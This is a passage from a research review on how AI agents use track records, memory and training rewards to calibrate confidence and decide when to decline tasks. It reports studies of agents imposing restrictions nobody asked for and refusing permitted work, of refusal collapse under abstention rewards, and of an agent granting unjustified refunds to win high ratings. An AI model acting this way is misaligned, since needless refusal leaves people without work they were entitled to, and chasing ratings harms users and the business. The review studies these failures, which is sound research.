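| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% |

An agent needs the same skill to use its own record, because failure at one kind of task is a poor reason to decline a different kind. These findings make it less likely that an inability to interpret track records would cause current models to misuse their own. But the findings don't show that a model would apply the same logic to itself, or that it could identify which of its own failures are relevant to a new task.

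Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) came closest to testing the effect of a false track record in *Nudgeability*. They let models reason about a question, then inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" into the reasoning, regardless of the model's actual ability. The model then continued reasoning and either answered or called a tool for help.

Across nine small and medium-sized models and two sets of questions, the models called the tool more often after the sentence of doubt than after the sentence of confidence, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points. The same sentence usually had at least as much effect when it was in the first person as when it came from an expert. A false record might therefore also have a large effect if a model accepted it as its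 own, though a list of results may not work the same way as a sentence in the model's own reasoning.

The extra caution was poorly targeted. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a changed decision as good if the model now asked for help with a question it had failed on its own, or answered one it had solved. The median share of good changes was 42%, only 2 percentage points more than if the same number of changes had been spread randomly across the questions.

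Some models did better. For Qwen3-4B on questions about a set of passages, 58% of the changes were good, 19 percentage points above the random rate. Even without an inserted sentence, most of the models already called the tool more often on questions they had failed than on questions they had solved, typically by about 6 percentage points.

Doubt about an expert's accuracy may not be the only thing that keeps models from asking for help. In a separate test, Saxena and Upadhyay offered the models a free expert and told them it was always correct. Depending on the model and the questions, the models still answered between 19% and 96% of the questions themselves.

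## Can a record of past failures make a judge worse?

Feedback often helps people, but in a large minority of experiments it made their performance worse. Records of failure can also make an AI agent worse at its task, make it confident in the wrong action, or stop it from doing things it should do.

### Feedback that lowers performance

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 comparisons between people who got feedback on their performance and people who didn't. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, so a typical person with feedback did better than about 66% of the people without it. But in more than a third of the comparisons, the people with feedback did worse.

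Chance alone would produce some negative results, but probably not that many. The comparisons averaged 39 observations each. If feedback always had a true effect of 0.41, only about one in ten comparisons of that size would come out negative, though this figure is rough because the comparisons varied in size. Kluger and DeNisi also concluded that sampling error could not explain the result. Bad news could not explain it either, since feedback about failure and feedback about success had similar effects on average.

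*Feedback Interventions* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1998) argues that feedback can hurt performance by shifting people's attention, since they can attend to only a few things at once. A programmer who learns that her patch broke the date format will probably think about dates. If she learns that she is the weakest programmer on the team, she may think about herself instead, which can upset her and uses up mental capacity she needs for the work.

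The pooled results fit this explanation. Praise and destructive criticism, which tend to make people think about themselves, both produced smaller benefits than feedback without them. Feedback also helped less on complex or unfamiliar tasks, so the people who most need it may benefit least. It helped more when people had clear goals. However, Kluger and DeNisi used the type of feedback to infer where people's attention went, and they admit that they don't know why feedback works on some tasks and not on others. Their analysis also covers performance, so it can't show whether feedback made people too confident or too cautious.

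### Failed steps in an agent's context

A record of past failures can make a language model a worse judge too, even without hurt pride. When an agent tries something that doesn't work, the failed action and the error message usually stay in the text it reads before every later action.

*The Cost of Failure* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent types commands to complete chores such as putting a kettle on a shelf. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed 40% of its tasks when it made no invalid moves, but only 7% when failed moves and error messages filled at least 40% of the text.

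This comparison can't show that the error messages did any harm, because difficult tasks lead to both more errors and more failures. Each failed move also uses one of the agent's 20 turns, so an agent that makes many errors has fewer turns left to finish the task.

The researchers therefore paused tasks a quarter or half of the way through and continued each one in several versions, all with the household in the same state and the same number of moves left. One version continued unchanged. Another had one to three failed moves and their error messages added to the history, and a third had the same number of neutral turns of the same length added instead. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, compared with the unchanged version.

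| Turns added | Point in the task | Failed turns | Neutral turns | Extra loss from failed turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −4.7 | −0.9 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −4.3 | −2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 25% | −5.7 | −3.8 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 50% | −6.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 25% | −8.2 | −5.6 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 50% | −8.8 | −5.9 | 2.9 |

With three turns, neutral text alone caused about two-thirds of the loss. The content of the failures accounted for less than 3 points of a total loss of more than 8. This extra loss didn't grow steadily with the number of failures, and a single failed turn added about as much as three.

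Wang and colleagues also deleted the agent's own failed turns. Deleting the latest one raised success by 2.0 to 2.5 points, and deleting the latest two raised it by 13.6 to 20.0. The agent did better without the error messages, even though they can contain useful information, such as that a drawer is locked.

The large gain from deleting two turns is harder to interpret. Deletion shortens the text as well as removing the failures, and no neutral turns were deleted for comparison. Only tasks with at least two failures could have two deleted, so the set of tasks also differed. Some of the agents may have been stuck in a loop that deleting the errors might have broken. In one example, a single error set off a series of invalid moves.

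The experiment covers only one simulated environment, and its failures were single moves within an unfinished task, while a track record lists the results of whole tasks. But it shows that a history of failure can lower an agent's ability. If success falls by 4 points and confidence stays the same, overconfidence rises by 4 points.

### Wrong lessons from earlier tasks

Many agents also keep a memory of earlier tasks. Some store the full log of each attempt, while others use a language model to turn the log into a short lesson, which is quicker to read but may be wrong. The log of a failed attempt may contain dozens of actions, and the result alone doesn't show which of them caused the failure.

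*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. Another model compared the runs and traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 20% of the cases, the item was false. In the others, the agent applied a sound lesson to the wrong kind of task, misread it or overlooked a better one.

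One false lesson was that the chore of examining an object under a lamp is complete once the object is next to the lit lamp. In one of the runs the lesson was drawn from, a pencil had been lying next to the lit lamp for several turns, but the chore ended only when the agent picked up the pencil. An agent that relied on the lesson switched on a lamp beside a vase, stopped, and failed the chore.

Lessons from failures can also make an agent give up a good action. In a crafting game, one such lesson ruled out a procedure that worked. An agent that had only the lessons avoided the procedure and failed, even though another lesson recommended it.

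Lee and colleagues tried to fix this by linking each lesson to the log it came from. The agent started with the lessons and could open the logs. They instructed it to do so when a lesson lacked detail, contradicted another or came from a failed attempt. The table shows averages over eight sets of tasks. The last column is the failure rate on tasks the agent had usually solved without memory.

| Memory | Average score | Failures on tasks usually solved |
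|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5 | 9.7% |
| Lessons only | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to logs | 90.2 | 4.5% |

An agent without memory sometimes fails a task it usually solves, just by chance. In fresh runs this happened 9.7% of the time, more often than with the agent that had lessons. So the lessons prevented more failures than they caused.

The links reduced failures further, but the agent with links was also told to check doubtful lessons. On the text-based games, it did better than the lessons-only agent even in runs where it never opened a log. It also reported using fewer lessons in those runs. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from treating the lessons with more suspicion.

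In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested three models on three sets of tasks. Agents succeeded 53.5% of the time with full records of earlier attempts, 49.0% with rules drawn from them, 49.3% with both, and about 41% with no memory. Memory therefore helped on average, but agents did worse with both records and rules than with records alone.

The best system, with a success rate of 59.9%, kept only the records. For each new task, it either showed the agent relevant records or used them to write advice that it deleted afterwards. When the researchers stored the advice for later tasks, the success rate fell in all four tests. Meta's Llama 4 Scout fell from 54.7% to 26.7% on household chores, but Qwen3-Coder-Next fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

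Wang, Panaganti and Zhou suggest that deleting a false rule may not be enough, because the rule leads to bad actions and a model that later reads the log of those actions may write the same rule again. Their evidence is only a correlation. Agents that had seen a suspect rule tended to produce logs that led to more suspect rules. But the researchers counted a rule as suspect if agents did worse when they retrieved it, and agents may have done worse with some rules only because they retrieved them more often on hard tasks.

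Another experiment tested the effect of false rules directly, on 30 tasks. The agent succeeded 40% of the time with correct rules, 23% with no rules and 20% with deliberately false ones. The false rules did little measurable harm compared with having no rules, since the difference was only about one task.

### A record of the wrong outcome

Even an accurate record can mislead an agent if it measures the wrong thing. Suppose a shop receives 100 refund requests, 30 of them unjustified. A careless agent grants them all and gets five stars from everyone. A careful agent refuses the 30 unjustified requests and gets one star for each of those and five for the rest, so its average is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8 stars. The careful agent has the lower rating, though it decided every case correctly and the careless agent got 30 wrong.

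*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in simulated customer service. The agent stored its past actions and the feedback on them, and the researchers tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. Shortly before, it had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund request, and it began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

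That was one incident with one model, so the researchers also wrote 40 test cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the model saw a record of earlier actions and feedback before handling a new request. The seven models they tested often chose an action that had earned good feedback but now harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, someone had been shot, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breaths. None of the models made such choices when they had no record.

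Telling the models to use the record only for reference and to decide independently reduced the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. Because Shao and colleagues wrote the records themselves, these figures measure how readily models follow a misleading record, but not how often real customer ratings would mislead them.

A proper scoring rule would not solve this problem. If the careless agent predicts a 100% chance of a satisfied customer each time, it gets a perfect Brier score, because every customer is satisfied. Its confidence is well calibrated, but about customer satisfaction, which is the wrong event to measure. An agent that judges itself by such a record has no reason to hand a doubtful refund to a person, particularly if customers dislike waiting. The record should instead show whether refunds were justified, which may require someone to check a sample of the decisions.

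### Restrictions nobody asked for

A failure can also convince an agent that it must not try again. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *OptionWorld* (2026), six AI systems managed simulated people's affairs, including insurance, housing and work, for 60 days and had to notice and deal with problems before a deadline. In 18.9% of the 1,936 failures the researchers classified, the main cause was a restriction that the agent had imposed on itself and that the task did not require.

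The share was 29.8% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and 23.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, but only 2.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra's figure is less certain because the researchers could not establish a cause for 39% of its failures. Astra also ran in a different setup from the others.

In one case, Qwen asked for a rent review on day 19. The request was rejected because the evidence didn't match the procedure. Qwen wrongly guessed that another record was missing and saved a note in its memory to try again once that record arrived. On day 24, it reported that it was still waiting for the record, although nobody had asked for one.

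Zhang and colleagues then gave an earlier model, Qwen3-Max, a note that wrongly forbade it to contact anyone about a problem. It made a permitted inquiry in only 5 of 60 trials. When they corrected the note to explain that it could ask questions but not make commitments, the model inquired in all 60. It still never contacted anyone in the trials with a genuine ban. The researchers supplied the false notes, so the experiment doesn't show how often models write such notes themselves.

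Low confidence can also cause needless refusals, as when calibration feedback makes people underconfident on easy questions. But an agent that believes it isn't allowed to ask may still be certain that it could ask successfully. Raising its confidence or lowering the threshold at which it acts would not help.

Specific feedback worked much better in the same simulation. In 99 cases, an office returned a request and named what the agent had to correct while there was still time to correct it. The agents sent an acceptable new request before the deadline in all 99 and solved the problem in 91. This resembles Kluger and DeNisi's finding that feedback works best when it keeps attention on the task, although the reason here may be different, namely that the agents didn't have to guess what went wrong.

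### Telling the harms apart

Lower ability, misplaced confidence and needless refusal can look the same in an agent's total earnings. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, gains $1 for each success and loses $1 for each failure. It succeeds at 60, so it earns $20. Each of the following would reduce its earnings to $14:

- A long log of failures distracts it, and it succeeds at only 57 of the 100 tasks.
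- Misleading ratings make it overconfident, and it takes on ten more tasks with a 20% chance of success.
- A false restriction makes it decline ten of the tasks, each of which had an 80% chance of success.

An engineer could find out which has happened by making the agent attempt every task with and without the record. If it succeeds less often with the record, its ability has fallen. If its stated confidence is higher than its success rate, it is overconfident. If it can usually solve the tasks it would have declined given the choice, it has been refusing needlessly.

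The harms can also interact. An agent that should attempt a task only when its chance of success is at least 50% should accept one where its chance is 52%. If a log of failures lowers that chance to 48%, the agent is right to decline, but only because the log made it worse at the task.

### A short summary or the full log?

A summary such as "You failed five of your last ten tasks" should avoid some of these problems. It adds little text and contains no failed actions to copy or lessons to misapply. In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, even a compact record of 50 quiz answers lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. But a summary can't correct a bad measure of success, so an average of 4.9 stars is as misleading as the ratings it is based on.

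Longer records sometimes helped in the experiments on memory. Lee and colleagues' agent did better when it could check its lessons against the full logs, and the agents in *More Memory, Worse Agents* did better with full records than with rules. But both results are about written advice, which can be false in ways that a simple count of failures cannot.

These results are compatible with the household experiment, in which failed turns did harm. The agent in that experiment had to read its failures before every move, whereas Lee and colleagues kept the logs in separate files, which the agent opened in only some runs. The full records in *More Memory, Worse Agents* came from earlier tasks and included successes the agent could imitate. An engineer might therefore put a short summary in the agent's context and keep the full log in a file the agent can consult.

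None of these experiments tested that arrangement with a track record, compared a count of failures with the log it came from, or measured the agents' confidence. A good test would give the same agent no record, a one-line summary, the full log, or, as a control, neutral text as long as one of the records. The agent would attempt the same tasks twice, once with the option to decline and once without.

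## What changes when the feedback is used to train the model?

Training on outcomes can improve a model's confidence estimates much more than putting a track record in its context has so far, and the improvement remains when no record is in the context. But the result depends on what the training rewards. The usual reward teaches models to guess, and a badly chosen reward for declining can teach them to decline everything.

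### Why models learn to guess

Suppose a developer trains a model on factual questions by reinforcement learning. The training program runs the model on the same question eight times and gets different responses, because the model generates its words partly at random. A checker compares each response with the correct answer and gives it a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. The program then adjusts the model's weights to make responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. It repeats this for thousands of questions.

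Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares each response's reward with the average reward for all the responses to the same question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, and that out of eight responses, two are right, three are wrong, and three say "I don't know". The average reward is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as it discourages a wrong answer.

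If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that declining to answer is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Of the ten popular language model tests the paper examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

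The paper argues that adding special tests for false answers won't solve this, because a model that always guesses will still score higher on the tests developers care about most. It proposes adding stated penalties for mistakes to those tests instead. When the penalty is hidden, a low one favors bold models and a high one favors cautious models. A model that knows the penalty can adjust to it, so a single model could do best at every level. Graders could then check whether the model makes fewer mistakes as the stated penalty rises.

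This proposal depends on models responding to the penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically declined to answer less than 1% of the questions and got more than 10% wrong. With one point per correct answer, a penalty of 100 and 10% wrong, a model averages 0.9 − 10 = −9.1 points per question. Declining every question would have scored zero.

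Mohamadi and colleagues blame training that never rewarded declining to answer. Overconfidence could have the same effect, since a model that is 99.5% sure of every answer should answer even when the penalty for a wrong answer is 100. Models don't ignore every such instruction. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, they often declined after a warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

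### Rewarding "I don't know"

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. To maximise its expected reward, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50% if λ is 1, or above 91% if λ is 10. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on difficult school maths problems.

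| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 88% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34% |

For every 100 problems, training with a penalty of 1 avoided about five wrong answers and lost one right answer. Training with a penalty of 10 avoided about nine wrong answers but lost about 26 right ones. These figures suggest that the unpenalised model would have solved about three-quarters of the problems that the model trained with a penalty of 10 declined. Declining them still makes sense if a mistake really loses ten points, because answering is then worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 91%. If a mistake loses one point, most of these refusals are needless, and the model trained with a penalty of 10 averages 0.60 points per problem, compared with 0.81 for the model trained with a penalty of 1.

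On logic puzzles, a smaller model trained with a penalty of 1 declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its share of wrong answers fell from 15% to below 2%. Mohamadi and colleagues also report that models trained on one set of medical exam questions showed the same trade-off on an unseen set. Both sets covered medicine, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

The researchers also trained a single model on all the penalties, stating the current one in each prompt. Its rate of declining varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points between the separately trained models. This weakens the case for stating penalties in the instructions, because even a model trained on stated penalties responded to them only weakly.

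Declining a problem is more useful if another model can try it. In another test, each maths problem went first to the strictest model, and any it declined went to the next strictest, ending with the model trained on a penalty of 1. Together, the four models got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. The last model did about as well alone, so passing problems on added very little. All four had started as the same model, so problems that are hard for one are probably hard for the others.

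*Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a small model to do something closer to escalation. The training examples show it refusing to answer an unanswerable question, then asking for the missing information or saying what is missing. But this teaches the model to spot faults in the question, not to recognise the limits of its own ability.

### How caution takes over

Rewarding "I don't know" can make a model decline far too often. When Mohamadi and colleagues raised the penalty to 20 on the logic puzzles, the model learned to decline every one. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easier puzzles after 80 rounds of training, but only 10% of them by round 300.

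In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) explain both the collapse and the recovery. If attempts succeed with probability p, attempting earns more than declining only when the penalty for a failed attempt is below p/(1 − p). They trained a small model that was right on 70% of the school maths problems it answered, so the break-even penalty was 2.3. The model still kept answering with a penalty of about 3, but with a penalty of about 9 it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems in both runs.

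A penalty of 9 corresponds to a threshold of 90%, so the model should have kept answering the problems it nearly always solved. Instead, it seems to have learned a general habit of declining. In a separate logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov found that, at the start of training, training the model on one case changed its verdicts on all cases almost equally. If the same is true of maths problems, refusals learned on hard problems will spread to easy ones.

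As long as the model attempts some problems, training also makes it better at solving them, and its success rate may rise enough to make attempting them worthwhile again. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between improvement and the disappearance of attempts. Once the attempts stop, the model can no longer recover, which is the hot stove effect again. If all eight responses to a question are "I don't know", they earn the same reward, so none is above average and the weights don't change.

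Even a small reward for refusing can lead an agent to refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), agents answered questions by searching for information. A reward of just 0.05 for refusing led an agent trained from scratch to refuse 99.9% of the time. Training on examples of refusals, without rewards, left the refusal rate too low, at 10–13%.

As a possible remedy, *TIAR* (2026) proposes basing the reward for declining on how often the model's attempts at the same question succeed, so that declining loses points on easy questions and earns them on hard ones. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with large rewards for good attempts and reducing them once the model has improved. On the harder version of their logic task, models trained this way kept giving the honest answer in at least 67% of the cases where a bluff was possible. Models trained with the lower rewards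 from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before partly recovering.

### Rewarding realistic confidence

A developer can avoid the collapse by having the model answer every question and state its confidence. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) recommends a repair of this kind. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model that states confidence q earns

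1 − (1 − q)² if its answer is right, and

−q² if its answer is wrong.

This is one point for a right answer minus the Brier penalty.

The Brier score is proper, so a model whose answer has probability p of being right does best by stating p as its confidence. Its expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². This increases with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

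Not every proper rule gives this second incentive. Suppose the developer used the logarithmic penalty instead, and the model had a 50% chance of being right. An honest answer, with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer, with 0% confidence, would score zero. The Brier penalty prevents this because it is never larger than the point for a right answer.

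Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets covering trivia, maths, science and common sense.

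| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | None | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Six other sets | Right or wrong only | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | RLCR | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The usual reward made the model more accurate on HotpotQA, but its confidence stopped being a useful guide to whether its answers were right. The model was right 63% of the time with an ECE of 0.37, which suggests it was almost 100% sure of nearly every answer. RLCR brought its confidence close to how often it was right, with almost no loss of accuracy.

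RLCR also improved discrimination, even on kinds of question the model had not trained on, with AUROC rising by 0.14 on the six other sets. The largest rise from Fang and colleagues' track records was 0.09, though in different models and on different questions. Some of the improvement may have come from the model expressing doubts that its uniformly high confidence had hidden. Calibration carried over less well, and the ECE of 0.21 was still large.

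Changing the reward improved calibration much more than changing the instructions did. When Damani and colleagues told the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

Damani and colleagues did not let the model decline to answer, but an engineer could add a rule that discards any answer whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, and could change that threshold without retraining the model. However, Mohamadi and colleagues' models scored higher than an RLCR-style model whenever mistakes carried a penalty, especially a large one. One possible reason is that a high threshold requires precise confidence near 100%, where the Brier score barely changes between 90% and 99%.

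Feedback can also train a separate program to judge the model. Damani and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the first was right. The second model's ECE was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets, nearly as good as RLCR. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) used small probes to estimate, from a forecasting model's internal activity, whether the model was right. The model had been trained on past events and its stated confidence was too high, but the probes' estimates were much better calibrated. This kind of feedback doesn't change the model's own weights, so it can't make the model worse at its task.

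### Training agents to predict failure

An agent has to judge a whole task, which may take dozens of steps. Hathidara (2026, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*) trained Qwen2.5-7B agents to state, at every step, the probability that the attempt would succeed. When the attempt ended, the training program scored each step's confidence c as 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent said 60% at one step and the attempt failed, that step earned 1 − (0.6 − 0)² = 0.64. The agent also earned rewards for completing the task and for stating its confidence in the right format.

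In the main experiment, the agent learned from its own attempts at household chores in ALFWorld. Hathidara tested four versions of the reward, with added terms to encourage moderate confidence, encourage varied confidence, balance successes and failures, or do a combination of these. ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12.

Much of this improvement came from the agent learning that most attempts fail. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 5.7% of its steps that belonged to successful attempts. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but failed attempts had more steps. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have an ECE close to zero without being able to tell which attempts would succeed.

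The evidence of learning is better in the first three steps of each attempt, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. It was 0.71 for an agent that Hathidara trained without the reward for realistic confidence. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

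Training mainly helped the agent decide earlier whether to take on a task. If the untrained agent took the first three steps of every task and continued only with the half where its average confidence was highest, it would succeed at 36% of those, compared with 20% of all tasks. The trained agents did no better. But before training, the agent's confidence at the first step barely predicted whether it would succeed. When Hathidara turned off the randomness in its responses, its stated confidence was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks he tried. Training raised the AUROC at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, so the agent could identify some hopeless tasks before spending any time on them.

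### Which tasks, or which attempts?

An agent's confidence can have a good AUROC without reflecting how the current attempt is going. Suppose an agent makes six attempts at an easy chore and six at a hard one, and its confidence stays at 80% throughout the easy attempts and 10% throughout the hard ones. That confidence separates most successes from most failures, but it doesn't predict which attempts at the same chore will fail.

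Hathidara therefore compared successful and failed attempts at the same chore. The AUROC in the first three steps was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable improvement. The comparison used at most 20 chores, so it could have missed a modest gain. The agent had learned more about which tasks it would fail than about whether a particular attempt was failing. This helps it decide whether to accept a task, but is little help in deciding whether to stop partway through.

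In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the trained agent became better at predicting early which attempts at the same game would succeed. But its AUROC in the first three steps was only 0.51, where 0.5 is chance, and an agent trained without the reward for realistic confidence did just as well.

The number of steps taken so far can also make confidence look more informative than it is. Successful attempts end early, so an agent that is still working after 40 steps has probably failed. To test for this, Hathidara used agents trained on recorded attempts in three environments, including WebShop, a simulated online shop. He compared their confidence with a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output.

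| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Confidence after training, with the effects of step number and length removed | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The formula predicted success better than the trained agent did in two of the three environments. But the last row shows that the agent's confidence also contained information the formula lacked. Before training, the AUROC of the agent's confidence was close to 0.5 in all three environments once the effects of step number and length were removed.

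### Does the scoring rule matter?

Hathidara also compared six ways of rewarding confidence in WebShop. They produced AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for an agent rewarded only for the task. One of the six, an improper rule, did about as well as the others, so having some reward for confidence seemed to matter more than its form.

This comparison has important limits. The test contained only about 20 successful steps, too few to reveal small differences. In 44% of cases, the agent rewarded only for the task did not state its confidence in the proper format, and the program recorded it as 50%, so part of the agent's disadvantage came from formatting. Finally, an improper scoring rule could push every estimate towards 0% or 100% without changing their order, which would not lower the AUROC.

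Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, found clearer differences in the probabilities themselves. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by a certain date. They gave the model only articles from before the forecast date and scored its probability against what happened. The researchers used five proper scoring rules and tested the models on 965 other questions. The table shows three of the five rules.

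| Scoring rule used in training | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Rule that mainly counts errors near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The last rule is proper, but it barely penalises errors at low probabilities, such as a forecast of 20% for an event with a 5% chance, which may be why it improved calibration so little. Turtel and colleagues ran most versions only once. When they repeated training with the logarithmic and Brier rules, the small differences in overall performance between the two varied from run to run.

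Training improved the forecasts by more than the model could have gained from learning how often the events happen. The events occurred in 28.5% of the test questions, and forecasting 28.5% every time would give a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model beat this by 0.018, and the models trained with the logarithmic and Brier rules beat it by 0.039. But most of the improvement was in calibration, and AUROC rose only slightly.

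The logarithmic rule didn't reward the model for failing on purpose here, because the model couldn't affect the news. But the model was forecasting outside events, so these results can't show whether it would become better at judging its own abilities.

### Training or a track record in the prompt?

Showing a model its track record takes far fewer results than training it does. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, ten quiz answers lowered expected calibration error (ECE) about as much as fifty did. Hathidara's live training used 2,880 attempts, and Damani and colleagues used 15,000 to 20,000 questions, with several answers to each. An engineer whose agent has completed ten tasks can show it the results, but ten are too few to train it on.

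Training also requires access to the model's weights, which an engineer who rents a model from another company may not have. Most of the work of training happens at the start, whereas the model has to read a track record again with every request. But training can also make each later answer longer, which takes more computation. The RLCR model wrote 249 tokens (words or parts of words) per HotpotQA answer, compared with 92 for the conventionally trained model, because it analysed its uncertainty. Without the analysis, it wrote 113 tokens and was less well calibrated.

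Training a model on feedback and showing it its track record both work less well on unfamiliar tasks, but training has transferred better so far. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on maths, its expected calibration error (ECE) on other subjects was 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the untrained model. When Fang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a record of answers about common misconceptions, it was still about 77 points too confident on maths. No experiment has compared the two methods on the same model and tasks, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

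Training can also damage other abilities. Damani and colleagues gave one version of their maths model 500 worked examples of analysing uncertainty before reinforcement learning. That version was the best calibrated on other subjects, but its accuracy on them was 44%, compared with 51% for the version without the examples.

The effects of training persist, which is a disadvantage when the agent's abilities change. Suppose training has taught an agent that it solves 40% of database tasks, and an engineer then gives it a tool that raises its success rate to 80%. If it attempts only tasks where it expects at least a 60% success rate, it may keep declining database tasks until someone retrains it. The engineer can delete an outdated track record in seconds, but removing a belief from the weights is harder. To build a new record, she would have to make the agent attempt some database tasks with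 the new tool.
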